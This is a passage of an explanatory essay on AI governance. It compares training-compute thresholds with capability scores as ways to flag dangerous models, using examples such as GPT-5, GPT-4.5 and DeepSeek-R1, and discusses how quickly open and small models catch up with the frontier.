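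GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ECI of 150, the highest at the time. Its estimated training compute was 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning training allowed developers to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. As an illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training could replace $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. OpenAI could have applied reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time, experiments and training data than the company could spare while competitors were catching up.

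| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above EU line (10^25)? | Above US states' line (10^26)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |

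The American threshold would have flagged the weakest model in the table and missed GPT-5, the strongest, although GPT-5's compute estimate is speculative and the true figure could be above the threshold. The EU threshold would have flagged every model except R1. Ranking the models by capability score puts GPT-5 first and doesn't require knowing its compute.

GPT-5's residual depends on which models it is compared with. Compared with GPT-4.5, it looks about 130 times as efficient, partly because reasoning models use extra inference compute that this figure leaves out. Compared with other reasoning models, it looks unremarkable. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 146 in July 2025 with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 scored four points more with 14 times as much compute, which makes it about a fifth as efficient if the 9-point conversion also holds for reasoning models. An analyst looking only for unusual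 efficiency could have missed GPT-5, even though it was the most capable model in the world.

Spending on research would have been a better signal than the size of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's disappointing score was little help in predicting later progress. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 by September 2026.

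### How far behind are small and open models?

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to pass that level. By April, the best closed model in the table led Kimi by 6 points.

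Public benchmarks probably understate open models' lag. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions. Developers can't easily train for questions they haven't seen, so the longer lag is a better guide to real use.

Models that fit on a single gaming graphics card are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI put them 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, based on a card that cost under $2,500. A Qwen3 model from Alibaba with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2025, less than eight months after o1 scored 52.

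How far small models lag behind frontier models varies greatly with the test. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, better than the best frontier model six months earlier. But in LMArena's user votes, it rated below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 18 months old. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer.

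Sometimes smaller models come close to a larger model's abilities with almost no delay. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs and published them along with it. According to Epoch AI, R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA and a 32-billion-parameter version kept most of that, scoring 62.1%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%, less than half of R1's score.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year. That seems right for skills like math and coding, where small models do well, but obscure factual knowledge may take longer because small models store it poorly.

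### Why the largest developers usually get there first

If capabilities spread this quickly, a small developer might seem as likely as a large one to produce the first dangerous model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this is usually not so. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute, so it includes cheaper chips as well as better methods. A rise in efficiency has two effects:

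- The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect raises the performance that a given budget can buy, including the largest budget.

Suppose a dangerous ability requires 3 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, efficiency improves 3x a year, and three developers each keep their training compute constant.

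| Developer's training compute (FLOP) | Years until it can build the ability | Leader's effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (the leader) | 1.0 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 10^25 | 3.1 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 10^24 | 5.2 | 3 × 10^28 |

Everyone gets the ability eventually, but the leader gets it first and has advanced beyond it by the time the others have it. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders increase their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, which widens the gap.

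The two-year wait between the first and second developers is longer than the lags Epoch AI observes, partly because the compute needed to match an existing model falls by more than 3x a year. At the median rate of 16x a year that MIRI found, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about ten months. Followers can also train on the leader's outputs, and anyone can use a model whose developer publishes its parameters.

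Not every efficiency gain has both effects. Distillation mostly widens access, because a student model rarely overtakes its teacher by much. By contrast, Epoch AI expects V3's main design changes to improve performance even at unprecedented scales, so larger developers could use them to pull further ahead. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise finds that the most valuable of these changes work best at scale.

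Pilz and colleagues note several exceptions to their rule. If performance reaches a ceiling, leaders gain nothing from further efficiency and others catch up. Thieves can steal a model's parameters. Some dangers may come from small, specialized models. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

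The record since 2023 mostly supports their argument. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. R1, despite its efficiency, came after o1. But the argument applies to companies, not to individual training runs. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were among the largest runs of their time, but neither did as well as GPT-5, which had a smaller final run and came from a company with a very large total budget.

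The first developer to build a model with a dangerous ability may not notice it. Pilz and colleagues point out that some abilities might become apparent only after release. They want leading developers to test thoroughly and share what they find, because the months before others catch up may be the only time to prepare defenses.

### Four kinds of model

The cases suggest sorting models by whether they are capable enough to be dangerous and by whether they are more capable than expected for their compute.

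| Absolute capability | Capability for its compute | Risk | Measure that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Above trend | Dangerous now, and others may soon be able to build one cheaply | Compute threshold, if training took little enough compute |
| High | On trend | Dangerous now, though at first only well-funded developers can build one | Residual |
| Low | Above trend | Little direct harm, but the same method with more compute could produce a dangerous model | Capability test |
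| Low | On trend | Little, unless the model has a specialized ability | All three, if general benchmarks don't cover that ability |

A dangerous model that is exactly on trend has a residual of zero. If models become dangerous at a score of 58%, this describes Model A, the invented model that scored 60% with 10^25 FLOP. An assessor who investigated only models with surprising efficiency would miss it. Claude Mythos Preview belongs in one of the first two rows, but outsiders can't tell which without knowing its training compute.

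Model B, which scored 55% with a tenth of the compute, is efficient but still too weak to be dangerous, so it passes a capability test. That is the correct result for deciding whether to release B, but B's developer still needs attention. V3 was in a similar position in December 2024, when it was ten points behind o1, and R1 narrowed that gap by about seven points within a month.

If the trend accounts for two years of better methods, GPT-4.5 falls below what its compute predicts, so it doesn't belong in the table. A compute threshold would still have flagged it. That false alarm would have meant some extra testing and paperwork for OpenAI, a small burden compared with the harm of missing a dangerous model.
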